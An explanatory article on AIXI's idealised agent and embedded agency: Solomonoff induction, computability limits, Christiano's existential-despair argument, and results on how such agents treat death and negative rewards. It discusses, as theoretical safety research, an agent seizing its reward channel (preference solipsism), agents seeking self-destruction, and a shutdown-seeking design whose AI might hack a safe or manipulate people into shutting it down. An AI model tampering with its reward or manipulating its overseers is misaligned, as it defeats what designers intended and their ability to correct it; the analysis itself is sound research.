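# How inductive agents misjudge their own embodiment: survival beliefs and reward tampering

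## What does an inductive agent believe about the world, and where is the agent in it?

An inductive agent learns about the world from the data it receives and acts on what it has learned. The best-known mathematical ideal of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI combines two older theories. Decision theory determines what an agent should do once it knows how probable the outcomes are, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction provides those probabilities when the agent does not know them. Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

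AIXI weighs every computable account of where its data come from, but critics later noticed that none of these accounts includes the process that weighs them and chooses actions. A real agent built this way would have a body, including a computer, a power supply, and a wire that carries its reward. Its beliefs about the computer's destruction and its actions toward the wire would depend on details of AIXI's definition, so the definition comes first.

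### Prediction by weighted programs

Given the start of a string of 0s and 1s, Solomonoff induction assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Its hypotheses are computer programs, run on a fixed universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program whose output begins with the string so far gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight.

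Suppose the string so far is 01010101 and only two programs matter. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 01 fifty times, then only 1s. Both fit the data. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, so the shorter program is favoured 8 to 1. These odds stay the same as long as both programs predict each symbol correctly. The programs first disagree at symbol 101, where the predictor gives probability 8/9 to a 0 and 1/9 to a 1. The symbol that arrives rules out one of them. The method therefore allows for sudden changes, but gives them less weight because they take more bits to describe.

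In symbols, the probability that the data begin with a string $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is the universal machine, $p$ runs over programs, $\ell(p)$ is a program's length, and $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. The probability of a next symbol $b$ is then $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives an equivalent picture: feed the machine coin flips instead of a program, and $\xi(x)$ is the chance that it prints something beginning with $x$. A particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 tries.

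If some program of $K$ bits produces the data, the predictor's squared errors are guaranteed to add up to at most about 0.35 × $K$ over an infinite sequence, where the error at each step is one minus the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. For a 13-bit program, that limit is 4.5. Each time the predictor gives the correct symbol a probability below one half, it adds more than 0.25 to the total, so this can happen at most 18 times.

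The weights depend on the choice of machine $U$. A different machine would make some programs longer and others shorter, so the 8 to 1 ratio might become 2 to 1 or 1 to 4. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists this as one of two well-known problems with the theory, the other being that the weights can't be computed. It gives the usual reply that predictors built on different machines converge as data accumulate. This is less reassuring when an agent is predicting its own destruction, because it can never collect data about that event.

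### From prediction to action

AIXI chooses actions as well as predicting. It interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history. Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines connected by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor write.

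A hypothesis is now a program $q$ that reads actions and prints percepts. AIXI's choice in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read this from the right:

- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ if the agent took the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The early part of those sequences is the actual history, so a program that got the past wrong contributes nothing.
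- The bracket is the total reward from now until cycle $m$, the end of the agent's lifetime.
- Each sum over a percept averages over the answers the environment might give, and each "max" picks the best action in reply to a given answer.
- The "arg max" at the front returns the action at the root of this tree of moves and answers. One cycle later the history is longer and the whole calculation starts again.

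For example, suppose one cycle remains and two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Under the 10-bit program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right gives nothing. Under the 13-bit program, left gives nothing and right gives 10. The weights are 8 to 1, so left scores 8 × 1 = 8 and right scores 1 × 10 = 10. AIXI presses right, even though the program with the most weight predicts no reward for doing so. How AIXI treats a danger to itself therefore depends on the weight of the programs in which the danger is real and on the rewards those programs output afterwards.

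The reward reaches the agent as part of the percept, a number on the input tape like any other. Hutter's idea was that people in the environment would send these numbers to dictate what is good and what is wrong. The formula adds up the numbers but contains no term for the people or for what they meant to reward.

The strong guarantee for prediction also does not carry over to acting agents, and Hutter concedes that they cannot have a bound of the same kind. This is because an agent can take an action it cannot undo, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol however badly it guessed.

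### Programs that fall silent

Some programs in the list of hypotheses print a number of symbols and then compute for ever without printing another, and much of the later dispute about death depends on them. In the example above, a third program, also 13 bits long, could print 01 fifty times and then nothing. It would fit the first hundred symbols as well as the other two do.

No algorithm can exclude all such programs in advance, because the halting problem makes it impossible to tell in general which programs will eventually stop producing output. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the mixture therefore has to include every program, not only those that yield proper probabilities.

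As a result, the predictor's probabilities can sum to less than one. At symbol 101 the three programs have weights in the ratio 8:1:1, so the predictor gives 0.8 to a 0 and 0.1 to a 1, and the remaining 0.1 goes to no symbol. A probability assignment that allows such a shortfall is called a semimeasure, and the missing 0.1 is its semimeasure loss. Rescaling the other two numbers to sum to one gives 8/9 and 1/9 again, as if the silent program had been excluded. However, Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability, and AIXI in its standard form does not redistribute it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to interpret it as ignorance.

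### Why study an agent that nobody can build

No computer can run AIXI. One can approximate the weights from below by running more programs for longer, but one never knows how far off the approximation still is. Hutter called AIXI's incomputability its major drawback from the start, and he also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Its running time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. Even with a limit of 100 bits, which is very little room for a theory of the world, the running time is about $10^{30} \cdot t$.

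Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one of the cruder approximations of AIXI learned TicTacToe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. With unlimited computing power, Hutter points out, playing perfect chess would be trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver or a survivor is solving. AIXI itself is also useful as a proposal for such a statement, and because it is exact, people can prove things about it.

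Studying an agent with unlimited computing power also helps with the question of embodiment, because if such an agent still misjudges its own situation, more computing power won't fix the error. But Martin and colleagues caution that the computable agents people actually build may behave differently from the ones in their theorems.

### Where the agent stands

Everything AIXI can believe about the world is in the programs $q$, each of which takes the actions as input and prints percepts. The agent's own computation, the sums and maxima that produce the actions, is to the left of the programs in the formula and outside them.

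Suppose AIXI ran on some impossible chip inside a robot with a camera, in a room with a mirror. Programs that model a room with a robot in it will predict the camera image well. They may come to model the robot's wiring in detail, and may correctly predict that a broken arm will no longer rise when the agent sends the action "lift". They can even model the chip as a warm piece of silicon. But none of them derives the next action from the chip's state, because they all read it from an input tape. AIXI's formula still selects actions $a_{k+1}$ through $a_m$, even on branches where the modelled robot has been destroyed.

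For this reason Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. AIXI treats its policy as fixed, so that no event in the environment can overwrite it. They mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who learns about the game from the screen and affects it through the buttons. The player does not suppose that the game is simulating him, and he is unharmed if his character falls into a pit.

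Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate the comparison with two characters in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in any of them. Emmy acts in the real world, which is larger than she is, so she cannot store even one fully accurate model of it. She has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and those parts can break or improve. Her choice of action is also a fact about the world she is reasoning about, which makes it hard to say what "choosing" means for her.

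Alexei is a Cartesian agent, whose model of the world places his own thinking outside it. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she reasons about. Any machine that people build will also be embedded, whatever its model of the world implies. The worry about AIXI is that it would be embedded like Emmy but would believe, like Alexei, that its thinking happens outside the world.

Rob Bensinger, then writing for the discussion site LessWrong, gave the worry its most quoted form in 2014. In *The Problem with AIXI* he named three signs of the agent's Cartesian outlook:

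- **Immortalism:** the agent expects percepts to keep coming whatever happens to its hardware.
- **Preference solipsism:** the agent cares only about its own inputs, so seizing the reward signal serves it as well as earning the reward.
- **Lack of self-improvement:** the agent does not grasp that a change to its hardware is a change to its thinking, and so has no proper reason to upgrade or protect it.

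Immortalism and preference solipsism are different kinds of fault. Immortalism would be a false belief, though it is disputable whether AIXI holds it, because the programs it considers include some that stop producing output. Preference solipsism involves no false belief. An agent that takes over its reward channel and collects the maximum reward forever does exactly what its formula specifies, but not what its designers wanted.

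Bensinger attributed all three to the boundary between agent and world, which only percepts and actions cross, rather than to AIXI's incomputability. The two are connected, though, because AIXI is incomputable while its hypotheses are limited to environments that a program can generate or at least approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when one AIXI meets another, the second makes the true environment too hard for any program among the first one's hypotheses.

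## Why can the agent not hold a true account of its own computation?

This problem arises even with a single AIXI. Its computer is part of the world, so a complete account of the world would have to reproduce everything that computer calculates, including the agent's own predictions. In some worlds, no predictor can do this, however much time and data it has.

### The sequence that proves its predictor wrong

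For any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next symbol, we can write a second program that runs the first and prints the opposite of each guess. When the first program reads the second's output, it guesses every symbol wrong.

Suppose the predictor first guesses 0 and from then on guesses that the last symbol will repeat. Its first guess is 0, so the second program prints 1. It then guesses 1 and gets 0, guesses 0 and gets 1, and so on. The result is 10101010..., an easy pattern to predict. A better predictor would spot the alternation, but printing the opposite of each of its guesses would produce another sequence that it always gets wrong.

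Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) works out how complex the opposite sequence has to be. The second program is the predictor plus a few fixed instructions that flip its answer, so a predictor a million bits long fails on a sequence that takes barely more than a million bits to generate. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be roughly that complex itself. If the predictor gives probabilities instead, the second program prints whichever symbol got the lower one, and the predictor still does no better than a coin flip.

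Logicians call this a diagonal argument. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used one in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the argument as a conflict between two demands on a universal method of prediction. No method can both eventually learn every pattern that a computer can generate and be run on a computer.

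Solomonoff's predictor meets the first demand, so it must fail the second. If some program produces the data, the predictor's squared errors are guaranteed to add up to a finite total. If a computer could run the predictor, a program could use it to print, at each step, whichever symbol the predictor considered less likely. The correct symbol would then never get a probability above one half, so each step would add at least 0.25 to the total, which would grow without limit. This contradicts the guarantee, so no program can compute the predictor.

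The problem arises in environments that depend on the agent's computation. For example, an engineer could attach a probe to the chip and switch a lamp on whenever the agent expects darkness. Most rooms contain no such device, and a lamp that did what the agent expected would cause no contradiction. The diagonal argument rules out a self-model that is right in every possible world, but not a rough one that works in ordinary worlds.

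### Why more computing power does not help

Giving the agent more computational power than any environment it considers does not solve the problem. AIXI has this extra power, and as a result it is not among its own hypotheses. This is because some incomputable quantities are further from being computable than others.

AIXI's environments are lower semicomputable, which means that a computer can approximate their probabilities from below. It can approximate Solomonoff's total for a string, $\xi(x)$, in the same way. The probability of the next symbol can't be approximated this way because it is a ratio, $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$, and both parts keep rising as more programs finish. For example, an estimate of $0.02/0.04 = 0.5$ drops to 0.4 if a newly finished program raises the denominator to 0.05.

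Sterkenburg's second diagonal argument shows that no cleverer method avoids this. Suppose a computer could approach the next-symbol probabilities from below. It could then print 1s until its estimate for another 1 passes one half. The true probability must also be above one half at that point, so the computer prints a 0, returns to printing 1s, and repeats this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges to correct predictions on it, which again contradicts the guarantee.

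AIXI's choices of action are even harder to compute. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives two reasons. The first is that actions may be tied. If two actions have estimated values of 0.7312 and 0.7311, further calculation may never reveal whether their true values are equal. The second is that Hutter's original formula for an unending future counts only histories that never stop. Leike and Hutter avoided the first problem by accepting any action within a small margin of the best, and the second by defining value one step at a time. With both changes, a computer can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on an acceptable action, though it can't determine when the guesses have settled.

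| Level | What a computer can do | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Calculate the value to any accuracy and know when it is done | AIXItl |
| Lower semicomputable | Approach the value from below | The environments AIXI considers, and their weighted mixture |
| Limit computable | Make guesses that rise and fall but settle in the end | Solomonoff's next-symbol probabilities; the nearly optimal AIXI of Leike and Hutter |
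| Higher | Nothing that is sure to settle | Exactly optimal AIXI with an unending future, as first defined |

Even the nearly optimal AIXI is therefore harder to compute than the environments in its hypothesis class, at least for some choices of universal machine. If a screen showed what AIXI would do next given the same history, a program that always predicted the screen correctly would compute AIXI's policy, and no such program exists.

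Making the hypotheses more powerful only moves the problem to a higher level. If they have access to an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer, the same diagonal arguments apply to any predictor with that oracle. Sterkenburg notes that this happens at every level of the hierarchy. The known exception is the reflective oracle, a special device that puts the agent and its environments on the same level.

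The programs that model the room can still predict what happens when AIXI moves a robot arm, because they read the action from their input tape and don't have to work out why AIXI chose it. They fall short only where the world depends on the agent's computation in some other way, as with the screen, a second AIXI, or damage that would change what the chip later computes.

People disagree about how much such an ideal can teach people who build real machines. Leike and Hutter require that an ideal agent be limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. A reader commenting on *Embedded World-Models*, an online essay about agents inside their world, went further and argued that theories of ideal rationality usually get their content from a level above the agents they are used to judge, so a theory meant to guide embedded agents would have to be subject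 to the same limits as those agents. Another reader replied that this was like wanting airplanes without fluid dynamics.

### AIXItl is too large for itself

AIXItl's running time excludes it from its own hypotheses, even though the agent is computable and so is not excluded by the hierarchy. With $l$ = 20, there are about a million ($2^{20}$) programs to run. If $t$ is 1,000, each program gets 1,000 steps per cycle, while AIXItl, which runs all of them, needs about a billion. A program that imitated AIXItl step by step would use up its 1,000 steps about a millionth of the way through one cycle.

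Raising $t$ to a billion would give a program enough time to imitate the old agent. But the new agent would need about $10^{15}$ steps per cycle, again a million times its own limit. Raising $l$ would make the agent exceed its limit by an even larger factor. An AIXItl can contain a much smaller AIXItl among its hypotheses, but never one of its own size, so if two identical copies met, neither could simulate the other.

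The running time is for one particular way of computing AIXItl's output, and a cleverer program might be faster. Legg's argument limits how much time such a program could save. The argument applies to running time as well as length because flipping a bit takes almost no time. A predictor that can learn every sequence computable within some time limit therefore needs about that much time itself, or more. At best, its own computation would be right at the limit of what it can consider.

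AIXItl can still use a coarse model of itself, such as "the machine in the corner usually goes for the higher reward". Such a model is short and fast, but it will sometimes be wrong, and nothing in AIXItl's definition connects "the machine in the corner" with the maximisation that picks the next action.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

If the trouble comes from giving the programs the actions as input, an obvious remedy is to make the programs predict the actions too. Wyeth and Hutter studied this variant, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff induction to the whole history of actions and percepts, treated as one string. People had generally assumed that it would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

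Ordinary AIXI updates a program's weight only according to how well it predicts percepts, while joint AIXI also counts how well it predicts the agent's actions. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one gave a probability of 0.9 to the agent pressing the left button while the other gave 0.1. Once the agent presses left, the first is favoured 9 to 1, even before the environment responds. The agent therefore judges an action partly by what it would indicate about the world, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. This can be sensible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that an agent facing an exact copy of itself can take its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

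Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI in one of the simplest possible environments. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. Ordinary AIXI has no difficulty with this. One of its programs copies the action, and if that program is 13 bits long, it starts with a weight of 1/8192 and never loses any of it, so the total probability the agent assigns to the percepts it has seen can never fall below 1/8192, whatever it does.

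Joint AIXI has no such floor. The hypothesis that the reward copies the action explains only the rewards, and joint AIXI's hypotheses must account for the actions as well. Wyeth and Hutter adapted a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. Its probability for the correct digit keeps dropping below 1 by more than some fixed amount, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks towards zero. If it dropped to 0.8 each time, for example, twenty drops would reduce the total to about 1 per cent.

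They also found a partial fix, which is to rescale the predictor's probabilities so that they sum to one. With this change, joint AIXI eventually learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts keep coming. The copying environment is deterministic, so rescaling pushes the correct digit's probability to 1 there. Together, the two theorems imply that in the original failure the wrong digit's probability was already approaching zero, and the rest was going to hypotheses on which the history stops after the latest action. Without rescaling, joint AIXI does not come to expect the wrong reward in these cases, but it never rules out that the percepts will stop.

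The theorem does not establish how long the learning takes, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance.

The failure is also limited to sequences of actions that no program could generate, chosen as if by an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that a working agent, which chooses its own actions, might never produce such a sequence. For example, an agent that found 1 rewarding and pressed it for ever would produce the history 111111..., which is very easy to learn. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because joint AIXI's actions come from a maximisation outside its hypothesis class, so they had no useful guarantee about what those actions would look like. It is unknown whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

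*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a condition under which an agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. The condition, called a "grain of truth", is that the agent's hypothesis class contains the real universe, including the agent itself. Joint AIXI does not meet this condition, and Self-AIXI, a design from 2023, meets it only with a suitable choice of hypotheses, which reflective oracles can supply.

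### When physics explains the agent's choices

An agent might also go wrong in the opposite direction, by explaining its own outputs too well. Paul Christiano (2011), in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, imagined an approximate AIXI running on a physical computer in an indestructible box. One wire carries its inputs and another its outputs. The universe follows simple laws that the agent can infer, and it takes another 10,000 bits to specify the signals on the two wires. Christiano compared two models:

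- **Model 1:** The agent's outputs set the voltage on the output wire. Everything else follows physical law, and the agent receives what arrives on the input wire.
- **Model 2:** The model ignores the agent's outputs. Everything follows physical law, including the computer in the box, and the agent receives what arrives on the input wire.

Both models fit all the data, and no experiment can distinguish them, because the simulated computer in Model 2 sends the same outputs as the agent, even when the agent chooses one arbitrarily. But Model 2 does not have to describe how the outputs take control of a wire. Christiano estimated that this makes Model 2 around 10,000 bits shorter, which would make it more probable by a factor of about $2^{10{,}000}$.

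In Model 2 every action leads to the same future, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. That alone would be harmless, since the agent could still choose by Model 1. But Christiano worried about models in between, such as one that matches Model 2 except that it predicts a huge reward if the agent ever outputs a certain string of 19 digits. Specifying the string and the reward takes far fewer than 10,000 bits, so this silly model gets far more weight than Model 1. The agent would output the string, get nothing, and turn to the next silly model. Christiano expected the agent's behaviour to be almost entirely arbitrary.

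One of several readers who attacked the argument in the comments on Christiano's post proposed that the silly models cancel out, because for each one that predicts a reward for a string, an equally long one predicts a penalty. Christiano had already called a complete cancellation outlandishly unlikely, and his numbers seem to support him, since Model 1 has so little weight that even the slightest imbalance among the silly models would outweigh it. Such an imbalance can easily arise. For example, if an agent is already getting the lowest possible reward, the prediction of a higher reward can still influence it, but the prediction of a penalty can't.

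A stronger objection is that Model 2 has to simulate the agent's computer. One reader observed that this leads to a regress in which the agent runs the model, the model runs the agent, and the simulated agent runs the model again. The results on computability and size make the objection precise. Christiano began by pretending that a physical computer performs perfect Solomonoff induction, but no machine can do this, because a program can simulate a physical computer and no program can simulate perfect induction. AIXItl is a program, but Model 2 would exceed its time limit by a factor of about a million. As defined, then, neither AIXI nor AIXItl can consider Model 2, although the argument that the agent would despair depends on it doing so.

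Christiano accepted that an approximate AIXI cannot simulate itself, but replied that he could not simulate himself either and still believed that physical law produces his behaviour. His argument therefore applies to a machine that, like a person, can believe a theory without running it in full.

How such a machine would weigh the two models depends on how it treats predictions it has not checked. Christiano saw that this might let Model 1 come out as more probable. Checking Model 1 against the output wire is easy, since the wire carries the agent's own outputs. Checking Model 2 requires simulating the computer, which the agent can do for only a few outputs. Suppose the agent has sent 20,000 bits, has checked Model 2 on 5,000 of them, and treats each of the others as a coin flip. Model 2 then loses 15,000 bits' worth of probability, which is more than its 10,000-bit head start, so the agent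 favors Model 1.

He doubted that this escape works. A sensible reasoner who has checked a theory 5,000 times without finding an error doesn't think it is equally likely to be right or wrong about the next case. The agent might also see a transistor in its own hardware switch just before the output wire changes. Model 1 would then have to explain the transistor by ordinary physics, and would gain little by treating the wire as a special case.

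These replies are reasonable, but they describe a kind of inference that nobody had specified, and the figure of 10,000 bits is an assumption. The argument shows that two models can agree on all the evidence and still recommend different actions, so good predictions don't guarantee sensible choices. It does not show that any particular machine would behave erratically. Christiano added that an agent that believed Model 1 would not be safe either, because it would think its outputs reach the wire by magic and would have no reason to look after the computer that really sends them.

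### Why faster hardware has no value to the agent

The last of Bensinger's three signs of a Cartesian outlook, the lack of self-improvement, follows from AIXI's formula. The formula values each possible future as if the agent will pick the best action in every later cycle, whether its hardware is fast, slow or broken. Better hardware therefore can't raise the estimated value.

Suppose a machine plans with this formula, but its chip is so slow that it finds the best action only half the time. In each of the next five cycles, the best action earns a reward of 10 and any other action earns nothing. The machine can give up 1 unit of reward to get a faster chip, which would find the best action every time. Its true expected reward is 25 with the old chip and 49 with the new one. But the formula assumes the machine always chooses the best action, whichever chip it has, so the machine expects 50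 with the old chip and 49 with the new one, and it keeps the old one. For the same reason, it would expect no loss from switching to a chip half as fast.

Experience would not easily correct this. If engineers installed the chip anyway, rewards would rise because the actions improved. The programs that model the world read those actions from the input tape, so they can predict the higher rewards from the actions without modeling the chip.

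The agent could notice some benefits of speed. If a faster chip shortens each cycle, a falling ball moves less between camera images, and a program can represent that like any other fact about the world. The engineers could also reward the agent for every upgrade. The agent would then install whatever earns the reward, including chips the engineers mistake for upgrades.

Including the agent among its own hypotheses does not automatically solve this problem. A version of AIXI with reflective oracles can represent itself, but it still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

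## Does the agent learn that it can die?

AIXI plans as if nothing could impair its later choices, but it does allow that it may have none, because some of its hypotheses are programs that stop producing output. Martin and colleagues (2016) interpret this end of output as the agent's death, and show that in a dangerous world the agent assigns death a lower probability as it gains experience.

### Death as missing probability

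AIXI can choose its next action only after a percept, so Martin and colleagues define death as the failure of the next percept to arrive. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, the chance of death in an environment $\nu$ is its semimeasure loss:

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)$$

If an environment gives probability 0.6 to a bright image, 0.3 to a dark one and zero to every other percept, the remaining 0.1 is the chance of death. This definition can represent any sequence of risks, because some semimeasure is always missing exactly that much probability at each step. AIXI doesn't know the true environment, so it estimates the risk as the probability missing from its whole weighted mixture of environments.

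A programmer might also model death as a state that the agent can enter but never leave, in which it receives the same percept for ever. The programmer must then choose the reward for that percept. Martin and colleagues proved that if the reward is 0, this model and the missing-probability model lead to the same choices. For example, if an environment has a 0.1 chance of silence, the programmer can replace the silence with a "death" percept that has probability 0.1, carries a reward of 0 and repeats for ever. The probabilities then sum to one. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities, and this change adds only zeros to that sum. Every policy therefore keeps its value, and the agent chooses as before.

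This proof uses the version of AIXI that defines value one step at a time, so the value includes any reward the agent receives before its percepts stop. Such an agent can plan around death without an explicit concept of it. It behaves as if death gave a reward of 0 per cycle, although nobody chose that number.

### Adding a constant to the rewards can make the agent suicidal

Suppose an agent knows its environment exactly. It can stay on a roof and collect a reward of 0.6 in each of its ten remaining cycles, or it can step off and receive no more percepts. Staying is worth 6 and stepping off is worth 0, so it stays. If its engineers then subtract 1 from every reward, moving the range from [0,1] to [−1,0], staying is worth −4 and stepping off is still worth 0, so the agent steps off.

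Martin and colleagues proved that if no reward is negative and some available action has a positive value, an informed agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. They also proved that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it can.

In most reinforcement learning, adding a constant to all rewards makes no difference, because it changes the total of every possible future by the same amount. Here the constant applies only to the cycles the agent lives through. The engineers could fix this by adding an explicit death state to the environment and shifting its reward along with the others. Death would then give a reward of −1 in each of the ten cycles, or −10 in total, and the agent would stay on the roof.

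Even when rewards are non-negative, the agent values survival only as a way to collect later rewards, so it will risk death if the expected reward is high enough. If the roof gave a reward of only 0.1 per cycle, staying there would be worth 1. The agent would leave for an alternative that had a 50% chance of killing it and otherwise gave a reward of 1 per cycle, because that would be worth 5.

Ordinary learning systems can show the same dependence, because programmers usually set the value of everything after an episode ends to zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) calls this standard practice and points out that the zero is not neutral. In imitation learning, where a system infers its rewards from demonstrations, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*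 (2020) describes how rewards that are always positive encourage the agent to prolong an episode, while rewards that are always negative encourage it to finish as soon as possible.

*DERAIL* (2020) includes a small test for this. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early by moving to a third state. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A learner biased towards stopping early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version. One remedy is to learn a reward for the final state, which is much the same as giving AIXI's environment an explicit death state.

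Martin and colleagues suggested that negative rewards might serve as a safety device. An agent whose rewards favour death would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Designers would not have to specify a forbidden condition that a clever agent could get round. They called the proposal tentative and warned that a suicidal agent is also dangerous and would need a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

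Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, developed a similar plan, in which an AI's only final goal is to be shut down. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe that the AI could open only by breaking cryptographic codes. Until it learns to hack, it does useful tasks in exchange for access to the safe. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down. A system trained to press a button might come to care about the button rather than the shutdown, and they mention systematically negative rewards as a possible way to avoid this. They also consider the objection that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, and argue that the problem is not so serious.

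### Each survived risk makes the world look safer

The agent on the roof knew what stepping off would do, but AIXI has to estimate such risks, partly from the fact that it is still alive.

Every risky environment has a safe twin, whose probabilities are the risky environment's rescaled at each step to sum to one. In the example with the two images, the risky environment assigns probability 0.6 to the bright image, 0.3 to the dark image and 0.1 to silence. Its twin assigns 2/3 to the bright image and 1/3 to the dark one. If the risky environment is computable, AIXI's hypothesis class contains both.

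Suppose a bright image arrives. The risky environment gave it 0.6 and the twin gave it 0.667, so the odds on the risky environment fall to 0.9 times what they were. If the image is dark, the ratio is 0.3 to 0.333, which is also 0.9. No image can count in favour of the risky environment, because the two hypotheses agree about everything except the chance of silence. In general, surviving a step with a risk of death $d$ changes the odds like this:

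$$\frac{w'_{\text{risky}}}{w'_{\text{safe}}} = (1-d)\,\frac{w_{\text{risky}}}{w_{\text{safe}}}$$

Here $w$ is a hypothesis's weight before the step and $w'$ is its weight afterwards. Only the absence of a percept could raise the odds on the risky environment, but an agent that receives no percept stops updating. Martin and colleagues concluded that the odds can never rise, and that they fall every time the agent survives a real danger.

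For example, suppose an agent begins with even odds between a safe world and one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. It predicts a 5 per cent risk of death on the first step. After it survives 20 steps, the odds on the risky world are $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.122 to 1, which is a probability of 10.8 per cent. The predicted risk for the next step is a tenth of that, about 1.1 per cent, but if the world is the risky one, the true risk is still 10 per cent.

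This would also affect an agent with negative rewards that is trying to die. Suppose it initially thinks a method of suicide is equally likely to work one time in ten or never. After 20 failures, it would put the next attempt's chance of success at about 1.1 per cent. It might then look for another method, which would be a problem if its designers had relied on it using the first.

### What the limit theorem means for agents that do not live for ever

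Martin and colleagues also proved that, in a risky and computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death from the actions it actually takes tends to zero with probability one. Their proof compares AIXI's predictions with those of the safe twin. As in the guarantee for ordinary prediction, the squared differences add up to a finite total, so AIXI's predictions must converge to the twin's, which always give death zero probability.

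They say the result holds regardless of the true risk, but a limit applies only to an agent that lives for ever. With a 10 per cent risk of death at every step, the chance of surviving 100 steps is about 1 in 38,000, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero. A theorem about what happens with probability one on endless histories is true in such a world only because there are no endless histories.

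An agent has some chance of living for ever only if the risks it meets shrink fast enough. If the risk is 10 per cent at the first step, 5 at the second, 2.5 at the third and so on, about 81 per cent of agents never die. But in that world the true risk tends to zero, as AIXI's estimate does, so the estimate is correct in the limit. The same is true whenever an agent survives for ever, except in cases whose total probability is zero, because an agent almost surely dies at some point if the risks on its history add up to infinity.

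For a world with constant risk, the proof shows more than the theorem, because its bound on the squared differences also holds when the twin generates the percepts. If the risk is always 10 per cent, whatever has happened so far, then the agents that reach step 1,000 have seen the same sort of percepts that the twin would have produced. Fewer agents survive $n$ steps as $n$ grows. The share of those survivors that still put the risk above, say, 1 per cent therefore shrinks towards zero, even though each has a 10 per cent chance of dying at the next step.

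### Why living for ever is not the same as being immortal

AIXI is confident only about what it has been doing. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where the agent can either take an action that is always safe and always returns the same percept, or jump off a cliff, which is certain to kill it.

Suppose AIXI always takes the safe action. The deadly environment and one in which the jump is harmless then predict the same percepts with the same probabilities, so the agent's relative odds on the two never change. After a million steps, it is almost certain that the next percept will arrive, but as unsure about the cliff as it was at the start. Martin and colleagues write that it learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". To become sure that it is immortal, it would have to take deadly risks and survive them. If a jump killed nine times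 in ten, surviving one would cut the odds on the deadly hypothesis to a tenth of their previous value.

Whether AIXI jumps depends on the weights of its hypotheses, although Martin and colleagues say it never will. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to programs in which the jumper lands unharmed and receives 0.9 per cycle thereafter, the expected reward from jumping is 0.54 per cycle, so the agent jumps. Rescaling does not determine how much weight those programs should have. When death is certain, every percept has probability zero, so there is nothing to rescale, and any program that keeps printing percepts after a jump could serve as the twin.

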